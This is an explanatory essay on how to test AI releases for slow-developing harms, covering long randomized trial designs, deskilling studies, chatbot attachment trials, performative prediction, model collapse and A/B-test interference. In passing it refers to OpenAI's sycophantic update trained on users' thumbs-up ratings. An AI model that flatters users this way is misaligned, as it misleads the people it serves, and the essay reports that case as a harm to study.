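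**A longer stage** is the only direct way to observe a harm that takes months to develop, but it delays the benefits of a good release, and some participants drop out before it ends. In the rofecoxib trial, 32% of patients on the drug stopped taking it early, compared with 25% on the placebo, most often because of an adverse event. Stephen Lagakos, a statistician quoted by HealthDay, warned that these dropouts may have biased the estimates. Users who feel worse may also abandon a chatbot, and the remaining group will then look healthier than the one that started.

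**Testing a high-risk subgroup** reduces the number of people needed. If the harm is ten times as common in the subgroup, at 1 in 1,000, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case takes 3,000 users instead of 30,000. Detecting a rise from 1.5% to 1.8% takes about 28,000 people in each group, compared with 287,000 for a rise from 0.15% to 0.18%. Williams and Scurrell argue for testing by stage of life, since a model that is safe for a typical adult may not be safe for a 14-year-old or someone with declining cognition. However, the company must either collect sensitive information and deliberately expose vulnerable people to possible harm, or simulate them, and the result may not apply to everyone else.

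A tester who relies on a single result may also choose the wrong subgroup. In the rofecoxib trial, the relative risk was 9.59 for patients with a history of symptomatic artery disease, but there were so few of these patients that the 95% interval ran from 1.36 to 416. In the British records, the increase was statistically significant only for patients without a history of cardiovascular disease.

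**An early indicator** is a sign that appears before the harm and is more common than the harm. In the rofecoxib trial, average blood pressure in the two groups diverged early, and by week 4 each group had had only one confirmed clotting event. Because the sign is more common, the samples can also be much smaller. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% in a warning sign takes about 8,100 people in each group.

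Confirming that the indicator predicts the harm usually takes the long study that the tester hoped to avoid. Drug regulation gives some reason for caution. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials* describes how the FDA's faster approval routes often rely on fewer and shorter trials, which may not measure the outcomes that matter to patients. Downing and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of later safety events seen in other drugs, although the two groups may differ in other ways that affect the rate.

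For AI, Williams and Scurrell suggest measures such as session length, how long a user takes to stop and how often the user returns. They caution that longer sessions may be healthy for adults but a sign of dependency in adolescents. Companies have another reason to be careful with these measures. In April 2025, OpenAI counted more frequent return visits in favour of the sycophantic update.

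## Testing effects that take weeks or months to appear

Researchers need a long study to confirm an early indicator or to observe a slow-onset harm directly. They give people the system for weeks or months, compare them with people who don't have it, measure both groups several times, and then take the system away. Few experiments do all of this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool.

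### Designing a long trial

Random assignment matters because people who are already lonely or unwell may choose to use a chatbot more. A group without AI shows what would have happened anyway, since people get better at a job with practice and their mood varies with the season. Repeated measurement shows whether an effect grows or fades. To measure skill, researchers also have to remove the AI at the end, because a good score with an assistant may be mostly the assistant's work.

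Wang and Baiocchi propose a design called the stepped double wedge, in which some people start using the AI late and others stop early. The design needs six groups if it has three one-month periods.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | AI | AI |
| B | None | None | None |
| C | None | AI | AI |
| D | None | None | AI |
| E | AI | None | None |
| F | AI | AI | None |

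In month 3, the researchers can make four comparisons:

- A minus B is the total effect of having the AI throughout.
- D minus B is the immediate effect, which first-time users experience.
- A minus D is the habituation effect, the part that comes from repeated use.
- F minus B is the skilling effect, the change in what people can do without the AI.

The total effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, and it can hide a decline. Suppose first-time users in month 3 make 6 more correct decisions per 100 than group B, while people who have had the AI all along make only 2 more. A trial with only groups A and B would show that the tool helps, but not that habituation has already removed two-thirds of the benefit. Group E can show whether lost skill returns. If it trails group B in month 2 but has caught up by month 3, the skill returns within weeks.

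Splitting participants into six groups makes each comparison less precise. A trial with only groups A and B estimates the total effect more efficiently, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering it when participants are few. They warn against another common design, in which researchers switch the AI on and off at random from one task to the next. Each person then does some tasks with the AI and some without it, and carries habits from one to the other, so the "unassisted" results may already show the AI's influence.

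The design assumes that the AI stays the same during the trial, so a company would have to keep one version of its chatbot unchanged for the participants. It also needs a comparison group that does not use AI, which is getting harder to find. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month pilot at a German university in which all 23 participants in the last wave used ChatGPT and 95.7% used AI daily. The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show how AI use over those six months affected participants' problem-solving. If 30% of a comparison group uses a similar assistant anyway, a trial will measure only about 70% of the true difference and need about twice as many people to detect it.

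### The skilling effect

The skilling effect is people's unaided performance after using AI, minus what it would have been if they had never used it. In Wang and Baiocchi's definition, slightly simplified, the effect at time t for N people is

λₜ = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢₜ(AI until t, none at t) − Yᵢₜ(no AI at any time)]

Here Yᵢₜ is the result for person i at time t, such as whether a doctor made the right decision, and Σ sums over all N people. A negative value means deskilling and a positive value means upskilling. Each person experiences only one of the two histories, so the researchers estimate the effect by subtracting group B's average from group F's.

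A small experiment with logic puzzles shows why the second term matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 American graduates to put six objects in order from five clues. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to a simulated AI that was always right, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and deducted a fraction of a point.

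People who had no access to help improved with practice, placing 1.95 more objects correctly per minute in the last phase than in the first. Those with cheap help improved by 1.32, so the estimated skilling effect is 1.32 − 1.95, or −0.63 objects per minute. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this and made it look as if working with the AI had taught them something. For people with more expensive help, who improved by 1.66, the estimated effect is −0.29.

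This is weak evidence of harm. The difference of 0.63 is significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level, and its 95% interval, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about −1.6 to +0.3. The difference in speed is somewhat clearer: the group with cheap help later took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds in the group without help, though its accuracy was no worse. Thirty-three of the 82 people who could ask for help never did, which probably diluted any effect.

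Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent longer on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. The number of requests made no difference once the analysis accounted for that effort. Participants chose how hard to work, so motivation may explain part of this. For a reviewer, the more useful finding is that scores during the assisted phase overestimated how well AI users would do alone. A company should therefore not use assisted work as evidence that its users have kept their skills.

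### Attachment and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first long randomised trials of a general chatbot. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. All nine resulting groups used a chatbot.

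By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less. However, the researchers did not control how long people talked, and average use ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day, so loneliness may well have been a cause of long conversations as well as a result.

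The comparisons between types of chatbot are better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to each type. At equal daily use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, although these advantages shrank or disappeared with heavy use. But holding daily use constant removes part of the engaging voice's effect, because that voice led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). The starting values for dependence also came from the end of the first week, so the comparison misses any dependence that had developed by then.

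A much larger project, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a chatbot's manner makes people attached to it. The researchers changed the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, apparent emotions and claims of personal experience. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

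The researchers wanted to know whether how much people liked the AI and how much they wanted to keep using it would diverge, as they can in addiction. To some extent they did. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But over the whole month, people with relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A moderately warm model produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest put some people off.

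Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern. For relationship-seeking AI combined with emotional conversations, they estimate one more person for every 11. They identified the pattern from questionnaire answers and did not diagnose anyone with addiction.

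We can be less sure that attachment grew over time than that it existed. Sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. This sadness may have taken four weeks to develop, or participants may have been reacting to the approaching end of the trial, in which case people in a one-week trial might have felt it too. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by removing the AI from different groups after one, two, three and four weeks.

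The month of conversations also brought no detectable improvement in wellbeing. Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the AI led to almost identical emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations and a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This estimate is precise, but it compares one kind of AI with another. The people who had a single conversation had also used AI, and participants were not randomly assigned to one conversation or a month of them.

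*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, September 2025) included a group without AI. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or on word games. They found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more human reported larger effects on their social lives, but mostly described those effects as good.

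With 155 people left at the end, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. So the trial is some evidence that three weeks with a companion chatbot do not make typical users much lonelier, but it could have missed a much smaller average harm.

These trials give good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change how attached people become within a month, though the strongest evidence comes from one project with one model. They do not establish that chatbots make people lonelier, and they are too small to settle questions about rare crises among users. By the rule of three, even if none of the 2,028 people in the main British trial had suffered a particular harm, it could still affect about 1 user in 700.

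### The same trial after one week

Suppose a company had run the British trial for five weekdays to decide which conversational style to give its chatbot. The published trends are enough to reconstruct fairly well what the company would have seen.

| Measure | After one week | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people find the AI | Relationship-seeking versions about 10 points ahead | 4 points ahead |
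| How helpful they find it | No difference | No difference |
| Whether it seems like a friend or a tool | Relationship-seeking versions more like a friend | About the same |
| Feeling understood by the AI | Near its highest | About 5 points lower across all versions |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | Not measured; one conversation had no detectable effect a month later | About 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions |

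The first row is calculated from the change in ratings per session. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points each session while ratings of the others rose by 0.19, so the gap shrank by 0.36 points each session and would have been about 9.6 points at the fifth.

The company would probably have chosen a relationship-seeking version, because users found it more engaging and no less helpful, and their mood was better after conversations. In four weeks the company would have learned that more than half of the advantage was temporary and that this version left people wanting more AI companionship without improving their wellbeing. As with the GPT-4o update, adding users to the test would not have helped.

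Stopping the word-game trial after one week would have misled reviewers in the other direction. On day 7, people with Replika reported a greater need for company or support than people with word games, 1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale. The difference remained on day 14 but was gone by day 21. Reviewers who saw only the day 7 result might have reported that companion chatbots increase people's need for company. The effect may have been real and worn off, or it may have been due to chance, since Guingrich and Graziano made about 18 such comparisons.

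### Whether AI use weakens skills

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel for growths that may become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, the type of growth that matters most, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

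The centres were taking part in a trial called ACCEPT, but this study was retrospective and observational, as Zhou (2025) states in a summary for gastroenterologists. Nobody assigned the doctors to use AI or go without it, so a change in patients or season could have lowered the rate.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects several published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. Budzyń and colleagues studied only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking while withdrawing the instrument. Neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. This is some evidence against the deskilling explanation, although advanced growths are rarer, so a fall in their detection is harder to establish.

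Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that doctors may have changed but question whether the change is harmful. In their letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they call it skill reallocation. If AI reliably points out polyps, doctors may practise spotting them less and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they find. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. That condition is important because lost skill also makes a system harder to withdraw.

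In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. They also suggested that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit they found from AI. If the doctors in those trials had already lost some unaided skill, the comparison group would have done worse than it should have.

A Norwegian trial then tested what happens when doctors lose access to the AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

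| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, and no group did significantly worse after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Their true rate could have fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, which is outside the Norwegian range, so a fall as large as the Polish one seems unlikely in this group. But the two studies counted different things, and the Polish estimate was uncertain enough that its range overlaps the Norwegian one.

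The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change between the first and last phases. But these doctors were still learning, and the final examinations came, on average, nearly two years after each doctor's first in the study. If they would have improved over that time without AI, the lack of change would mean a negative skilling effect rather than no effect. The trial had no group that never used AI, so there is no way to tell from its data whether they would have improved. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

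There is also some evidence that training with AI helps. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found better results on quality measures among those who had trained with AI. With only six doctors and no random assignment, differences between the doctors themselves could easily explain the result.

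Outside medicine, the warning signs come mostly from experiments on particular tasks. Wu and colleagues summarise two from 2026. Shen and Tamkin found that AI help with programming can weaken people's grasp of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, although people who stayed mentally engaged kept learning. Liu and colleagues, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that help with mathematics and reading comprehension improved people's immediate results but made them give up sooner and do worse on their own afterwards. Neither study followed people through months of ordinary use, so they are better evidence that AI can interfere with learning a task than that it erodes an established skill.

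Experience with older tools is mixed but more reassuring overall. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' problem-solving. In aviation, however, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation and diagnose failures. Tests for deskilling therefore have to measure the right skill, because a programmer who still types correct code quickly may have become worse at diagnosing why a program fails.

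No study has yet established or ruled out that months of AI use weaken a professional's skills. Only one experiment in the table combined random assignment, a group without AI and a test of unaided skill after the AI was removed, and it gave people access to AI help for just 20 minutes.

| Study | People | Time with AI | Random assignment | Group without AI | Test after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
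| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Yes | No | No |
| Kirk and colleagues, main trial | 2,028 | Four weeks | Yes | No | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Yes | Yes | Survey four weeks later |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 doctors | Up to three months | No | No | Unaided examinations, with AI still in routine use |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors | 69 to 312 examinations each | No | No | Yes |
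| Wu and colleagues | 124 | 20 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How many doctors a proper trial would need

A trial of deskilling needs many people as well as many tasks. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power would take about 820 examinations in each group if every examination came from a different doctor. But examinations by the same doctor resemble one another, so each adds less information. If differences between doctors account for 4% of the variation, which roughly fits the spread in the Norwegian figures, 100 examinations by one doctor give about as much information as 20 by separate doctors. At 100 examinations per doctor, each group then needs about 41 doctors, or 82 in all. Testing everyone before the trial would reduce that number, but 13 or 19 doctors would still probably be too few.

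The final phase also takes away help that doctors may need. In Norway, inexperienced doctors had found more polyps with the AI, and a hospital may reasonably hesitate to withdraw it for the sake of a measurement. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation without AI, and separate records of performance with and without it. Simulations would pose no risk to patients and would give doctors practice as well as a test. But if every doctor uses AI the rest of the time, the hospital will learn only whether unaided performance is changing, and will need a comparison group to find out why.

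## Testing for changes that the release itself causes

Long trials compare people who use a system with people who don't, on the assumption that the system affects only the first group. That assumption fails when a release changes everyone's surroundings or the data the company uses to train its next version. If a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down a quiet road, the road gets busier for drivers without the app too. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning, studies these "performative effects" mathematically.

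### A model that moves its own target

Suppose a video platform predicts how many minutes a day people will spend on cookery videos, and promotes them more when the prediction is higher. Without promotion, people would watch for 10 minutes on average. Each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing, so if the model predicts θ minutes, people actually watch for an average of 10 + 0.5θ minutes.

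At first θ is 0 and people watch for 10 minutes on average. The platform retrains the model to predict 10, and the extra promotion raises the mean to 15. The next model predicts 15, which raises the mean to 17.5. Later models predict 17.5, then 18.75, and their predictions approach 20.

Each model exactly fits its training data, and the error after release halves from one model to the next, from 5 minutes to 2.5 to 1.25. A reviewer who looked only at accuracy would see steady improvement while viewing time almost doubled.

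Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once model θ is in use. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own release produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, a measure of the model's error on one data point. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data from D(θ) better, so retraining returns the same model. On the video platform, a prediction of 20 is stable because it produces a mean of 20.

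### Why a stable model need not be a good one

A company can check stability with data it already has, by retraining the model and seeing whether it changes. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), compares stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them. Checking optimality is harder because the company has no data on what people would do under a model it has not released.

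With squared error, 20 happens to be both stable and optimal for the video platform. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the two differ, which I adapt here with invented numbers. Suppose that 70% of group A and 30% of group B would pass a course if nobody made predictions. Suppose also that predictions are partly self-fulfilling, so that for every 10 points a group's predicted pass rate is above or below 50%, its true rate moves 2 points in the same direction.

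The stable model predicts rates of 75% and 25%, and both match the rates that result. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, but the true rates are then 77% and 23%. Although it is wrong about both groups, its average squared error is lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because it pushes the groups' rates further apart, which makes each student's result easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Both terms describe how well a model predicts, so a reviewer has to judge separately whether the students are better off.

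A stable model can also predict very badly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites worst cases in which stable models have the highest possible performative risk.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can move when the model moves by one unit. The curvature γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit. The smoothness β is the most the slope of the loss can change when the model or a data point moves by one unit. Repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people react weakly to the model and the loss rises sharply away from the best fit. Each retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

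For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. On the video platform, ε is 0.5, so the distance to 20 halves each time. Other feedback strengths give very different results.

| True mean | Successive predictions, starting from 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5θ | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approaches 20 |
| 10 + θ | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Rises by 10 each time |
| 10 + 1.2θ | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Rises faster and faster |
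| 10 − 0.5θ | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Approaches 6.67 |
| 10 − θ | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates for ever |

In the second row no stable prediction exists, because no number equals itself plus 10. Real viewing time would stop rising eventually, since a day has only 24 hours. The last two rows describe self-negating predictions. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a forecast of a fast journey, which attracts drivers and slows the road down. The paper also proves that γ/β is a sharp threshold for gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains most modern models. Beyond it, gradient descent may never settle.

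*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) adds a way to measure the feedback, which needs only three successive models if nothing else changes. On the video platform, the prediction rises by 10 and then by 5, so the feedback is 5/10, or 0.5. From this, the company can calculate that retraining will end at 20. The method fails if the audience is also changing for other reasons, which is common, but it takes almost no effort to try.

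Hardt also shows that retraining can settle under strong feedback if the company adds a penalty for large predictions. With a true mean of 10 + 1.2θ and a suitable penalty, the model settles at 12.5 minutes while people watch for 25. The predictions can still rank the videos correctly if feedback is equally strong for all of them, because every prediction is then too low by the same proportion. Suppose instead that feedback is 0.5 for a video people would watch for 10 minutes without promotion, and 0.2 for one they would watch for 12. Without a penalty, retraining settles at 20 and 15 minutes, so the less popular video ranks higher.

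Sudden cut-offs cause a different problem, because they can leave no single model stable. Suppose a school helps every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%, and pupils graduate only with this help. A low prediction leads to success, so the retrained model predicts success, the school withdraws the help and the pupils fail. Farina and Perdomo show, without assuming anything about how people respond, that a company can still achieve stability on average by choosing at random among successive versions. Their proof requires a learning method that does almost as well over time as the best fixed model. The company must also keep many old versions in use, and pupils' treatment would depend partly on luck.

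These results are a useful guide to what can go wrong, but most do not apply directly to chatbots, because the proofs mainly concern losses with a simple bowl shape and the loss of a large neural network is much more irregular.

### Predictive policing

Police forces have used software to decide where to send patrols based on records of past crime. Patrols add the crimes they find to those records, but they find crime only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two areas of a city. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching area and, if they find a crime, add a ball of the same colour.

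If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually receives all the patrols. If the rates are equal, the final split of patrols depends on chance and the initial records, so the police never learn that the rates are the same.

Ensign and colleagues then simulated two areas of Oakland, California, that started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Based on estimates of drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation it eventually received 100%.

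Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where police patrol. If reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, the urn formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, much closer to 56.7%. The researchers also ran PredPol, a widely used commercial system, for a simulated year. Its allocations fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct share. Even a large number of resident reports did not remove the problem.

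One proposed correction is to discard discovered crimes from the data in proportion to patrols. If one of two areas receives 90% of patrols, the police discard 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there and 10% of those discovered in the other area. This removes the bias from uneven patrols, but if the two areas have equal crime, it also discards 82% of all discoveries. Officers probably notice or record crime differently in different areas, and the correction may then fail.

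Evidence that this happened in a real city is much weaker. Lum and Isaac, whose 2016 study supplied the Oakland data, also simulated what PredPol would do if the city's police used it. The American Mathematical Society quotes them as writing that such software predicts "future policing, not future crime." Neither simulation accounts for patrols deterring crime, which would push the records in the opposite direction.

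Police in Kent, England, adopted PredPol in 2013, and street violence fell by 6% after a four-month trial, according to the Eticas Foundation, which cites the BBC. The result is encouraging, although the fall could have had other causes. The trial also doesn't show where patrols would go after several years of retraining, which is the question the simulations raise.

Banks and employers have a similar problem. A bank, for example, never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid a loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining a model only on the people it accepted can undermine the guarantee that repeated retraining settles on a stable model. A reviewer should therefore ask which outcomes are missing from the training data and whether an earlier version of the model is the cause.

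### Language models trained on model-written text

Companies train language models partly on text from the web, which includes text written by earlier models. Researchers worry that this could cause model collapse, in which successive models lose parts of the range of human writing.

The loss can happen through ordinary sampling error. Suppose an expression occurs in 1 of every 10,000 sentences. A sample of 10,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of missing it. If a model trained on that sample never produces the expression, and the next model learns only from the first one's output, the expression is permanently lost. Real training sets are far larger, but they also include much rarer material, such as facts about small towns or the vocabulary of minor dialects.

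The best reply to this worry is that companies can also train on human-written text. Hardt cites work by Bertrand and colleagues and by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which adding or keeping real data stabilized the loop. He also derives how quickly fresh human text corrects a model. If 10% of each new training set is human and 90% comes from the latest model, each round removes a tenth of the model's remaining difference from human writing. About 35% of the original difference is left after 10 rounds, and about 10% after 22.

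Keeping old human data helps because the original text keeps anchoring the model. It helps less if the company also keeps everything that flawed earlier models wrote. In Hardt's formula for a pool that only grows, with 10% human text in each addition, reducing the difference to a tenth would take about 10 billion rounds instead of 22. The company should therefore label model-written text so that it can leave that text out later.

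These calculations assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they leave out the sampling error that makes rare expressions disappear. They are good evidence that collapse is avoidable, but a company can't use them to work out how much human text it needs to preserve a rare dialect. They also assume that human writing stays the same, though language models may be changing it.

### Whether assistants make people write and think alike

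Controlled experiments show that AI suggestions can make texts more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative and better written, but those stories also resembled one another more. A test based on each user's rating would detect the improvement in individual stories but miss the loss of variety across them.

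*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States. AI suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. The study was small, but it is fairly good evidence about text that people write with an assistant. It did not test how the participants wrote months later without one.

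The evidence about people's views is weaker. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) analysed records of real conversations with GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out. A feedback loop between people and models would produce such drops. But people were not randomly assigned to the new versions, and the mix of users and tasks may have changed at the same time, so it is too early to conclude that assistants are narrowing what people believe.

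### Why an ordinary A/B test misses these effects

An A/B test can detect some performative effects. If the video platform raises its predictions for half its users and promotes more videos to them, those users will watch more than the others. The test fails when one person's version of the system affects another person's result, a problem statisticians call interference.

Suppose an update to a writing assistant improves each user's work by 1 point on some scale of quality, but also makes more work read alike. This sameness lowers the value of everyone's work, whether or not they have the update. The loss grows in proportion to the share of people with the update and reaches 3 points when everyone has it.

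| Stage | People with the update | People without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test with 1% of people | +0.97 | −0.03 | +1 |
| Release to 99% of people | −1.97 | −2.97 | +1 |
| Release to everyone | −2 | Nobody left | Unknown |

The test shows a gain of 1 point, but full release makes everyone 2 points worse off. The comparison doesn't show the loss because it affects both groups equally. A company could instead compare the untreated group with its own past, but in the test that group has lost only 0.03 points. Detecting an effect a hundred times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many people, and the untreated group's work may have changed for many other reasons.

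Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how much a company can learn about future users from existing ones when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. They also find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The paper does not cover A/B tests, but it gives good reason to doubt that a small group's reaction will carry over to everyone.

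A/B tests miss feedback loops that run through training data for another reason. The test compares two finished models, but the harm appears in a later model trained on data collected from the first two, as when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings. If a company pools the data from both groups, the next model inherits the effects of both versions, leaving no unaffected model to compare it with.

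### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomizing whole communities | Effects that people have on one another within a community | Effects that spread between communities | Many more people, and a partial release for months |
| Staggered rollout | The same effects, as each community joins | Effects slower than the gap between groups | A delay for the last communities |
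| Long-term holdout group | Effects of long use on each user | Anything that also affects the holdout group | An old version to maintain, with its old faults |
| Frozen reference dataset | Drift in models and data since a fixed date | The cause of the drift | Collection, protection and regular review |

**Randomizing whole communities** means giving the update to everyone in some schools, firms or towns and to nobody in others. If pupils influence one another's writing mainly within their own school, comparing schools shows the full effect. This takes more pupils, because pupils in one school resemble one another, much as examinations by one doctor do. With 1,000 pupils in each school and 1% of the variation lying between schools, detecting the earlier example's rise from 1.5% to 1.8% would take about 308 schools (308,000 pupils) in each group, instead of 28,000 unconnected pupils. The schools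 must also be fairly isolated. Text that reaches the public web affects all of them, and pupils without the update can use a competitor's assistant.

**Staggered rollout** eventually gives every community the update, in random order. This may be the easiest remedy to adopt because companies already release in stages. Many of them start with the most willing customers, who may differ from everyone else, and random order removes that bias. The comparison ends when the last community gets the update, so if an effect takes six months to develop, that community has to wait longer than six months.

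**A long-term holdout group** keeps a small random share of users on the old version after release. It suits harms that build up in each user, such as lost skills or growing dependence, but is much less useful for interference. In the writing example, a comparison with a 1% holdout group would still show a gain of 1 point, because the release changes conditions for the holdout group too. For a service with 1.2 billion users, a 1% holdout would also withhold improvements, including safety improvements, from 12 million people.

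**A frozen reference dataset** is a record from before the release, such as human writing from a known date. On the video platform, comparing the current average with the original 10 minutes would show that the audience had changed even though every new model was accurate. It would not show whether promotion or better videos had caused the change. The company must keep the dataset out of training, or its models will learn to match it. It also has to allow for ordinary change, since a model that matched the writing of 2020 would be out of date.

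The reference dataset is the only one of the four that a company can't create after release. Once model-written text has spread through the web, nobody can collect a clean sample of what people would have written without it. It therefore makes sense to save the reference dataset first, then randomize the order of the rollout, and reserve trials of whole communities for effects the company has a specific reason to suspect.

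## Testing separately approved systems together

A release can also cause harm by interacting with other systems. Two shops may each test a pricing program and find that it doesn't raise prices, yet customers may pay more once both shops use one. Neither test could have shown this, because neither included the other shop's program.

### How sound parts make an unsafe whole

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow traced some disasters to a combination of complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little chance to stop it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, and operators misread the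 situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will sooner or later have such an accident, however careful its staff, and that society should abandon some technologies.

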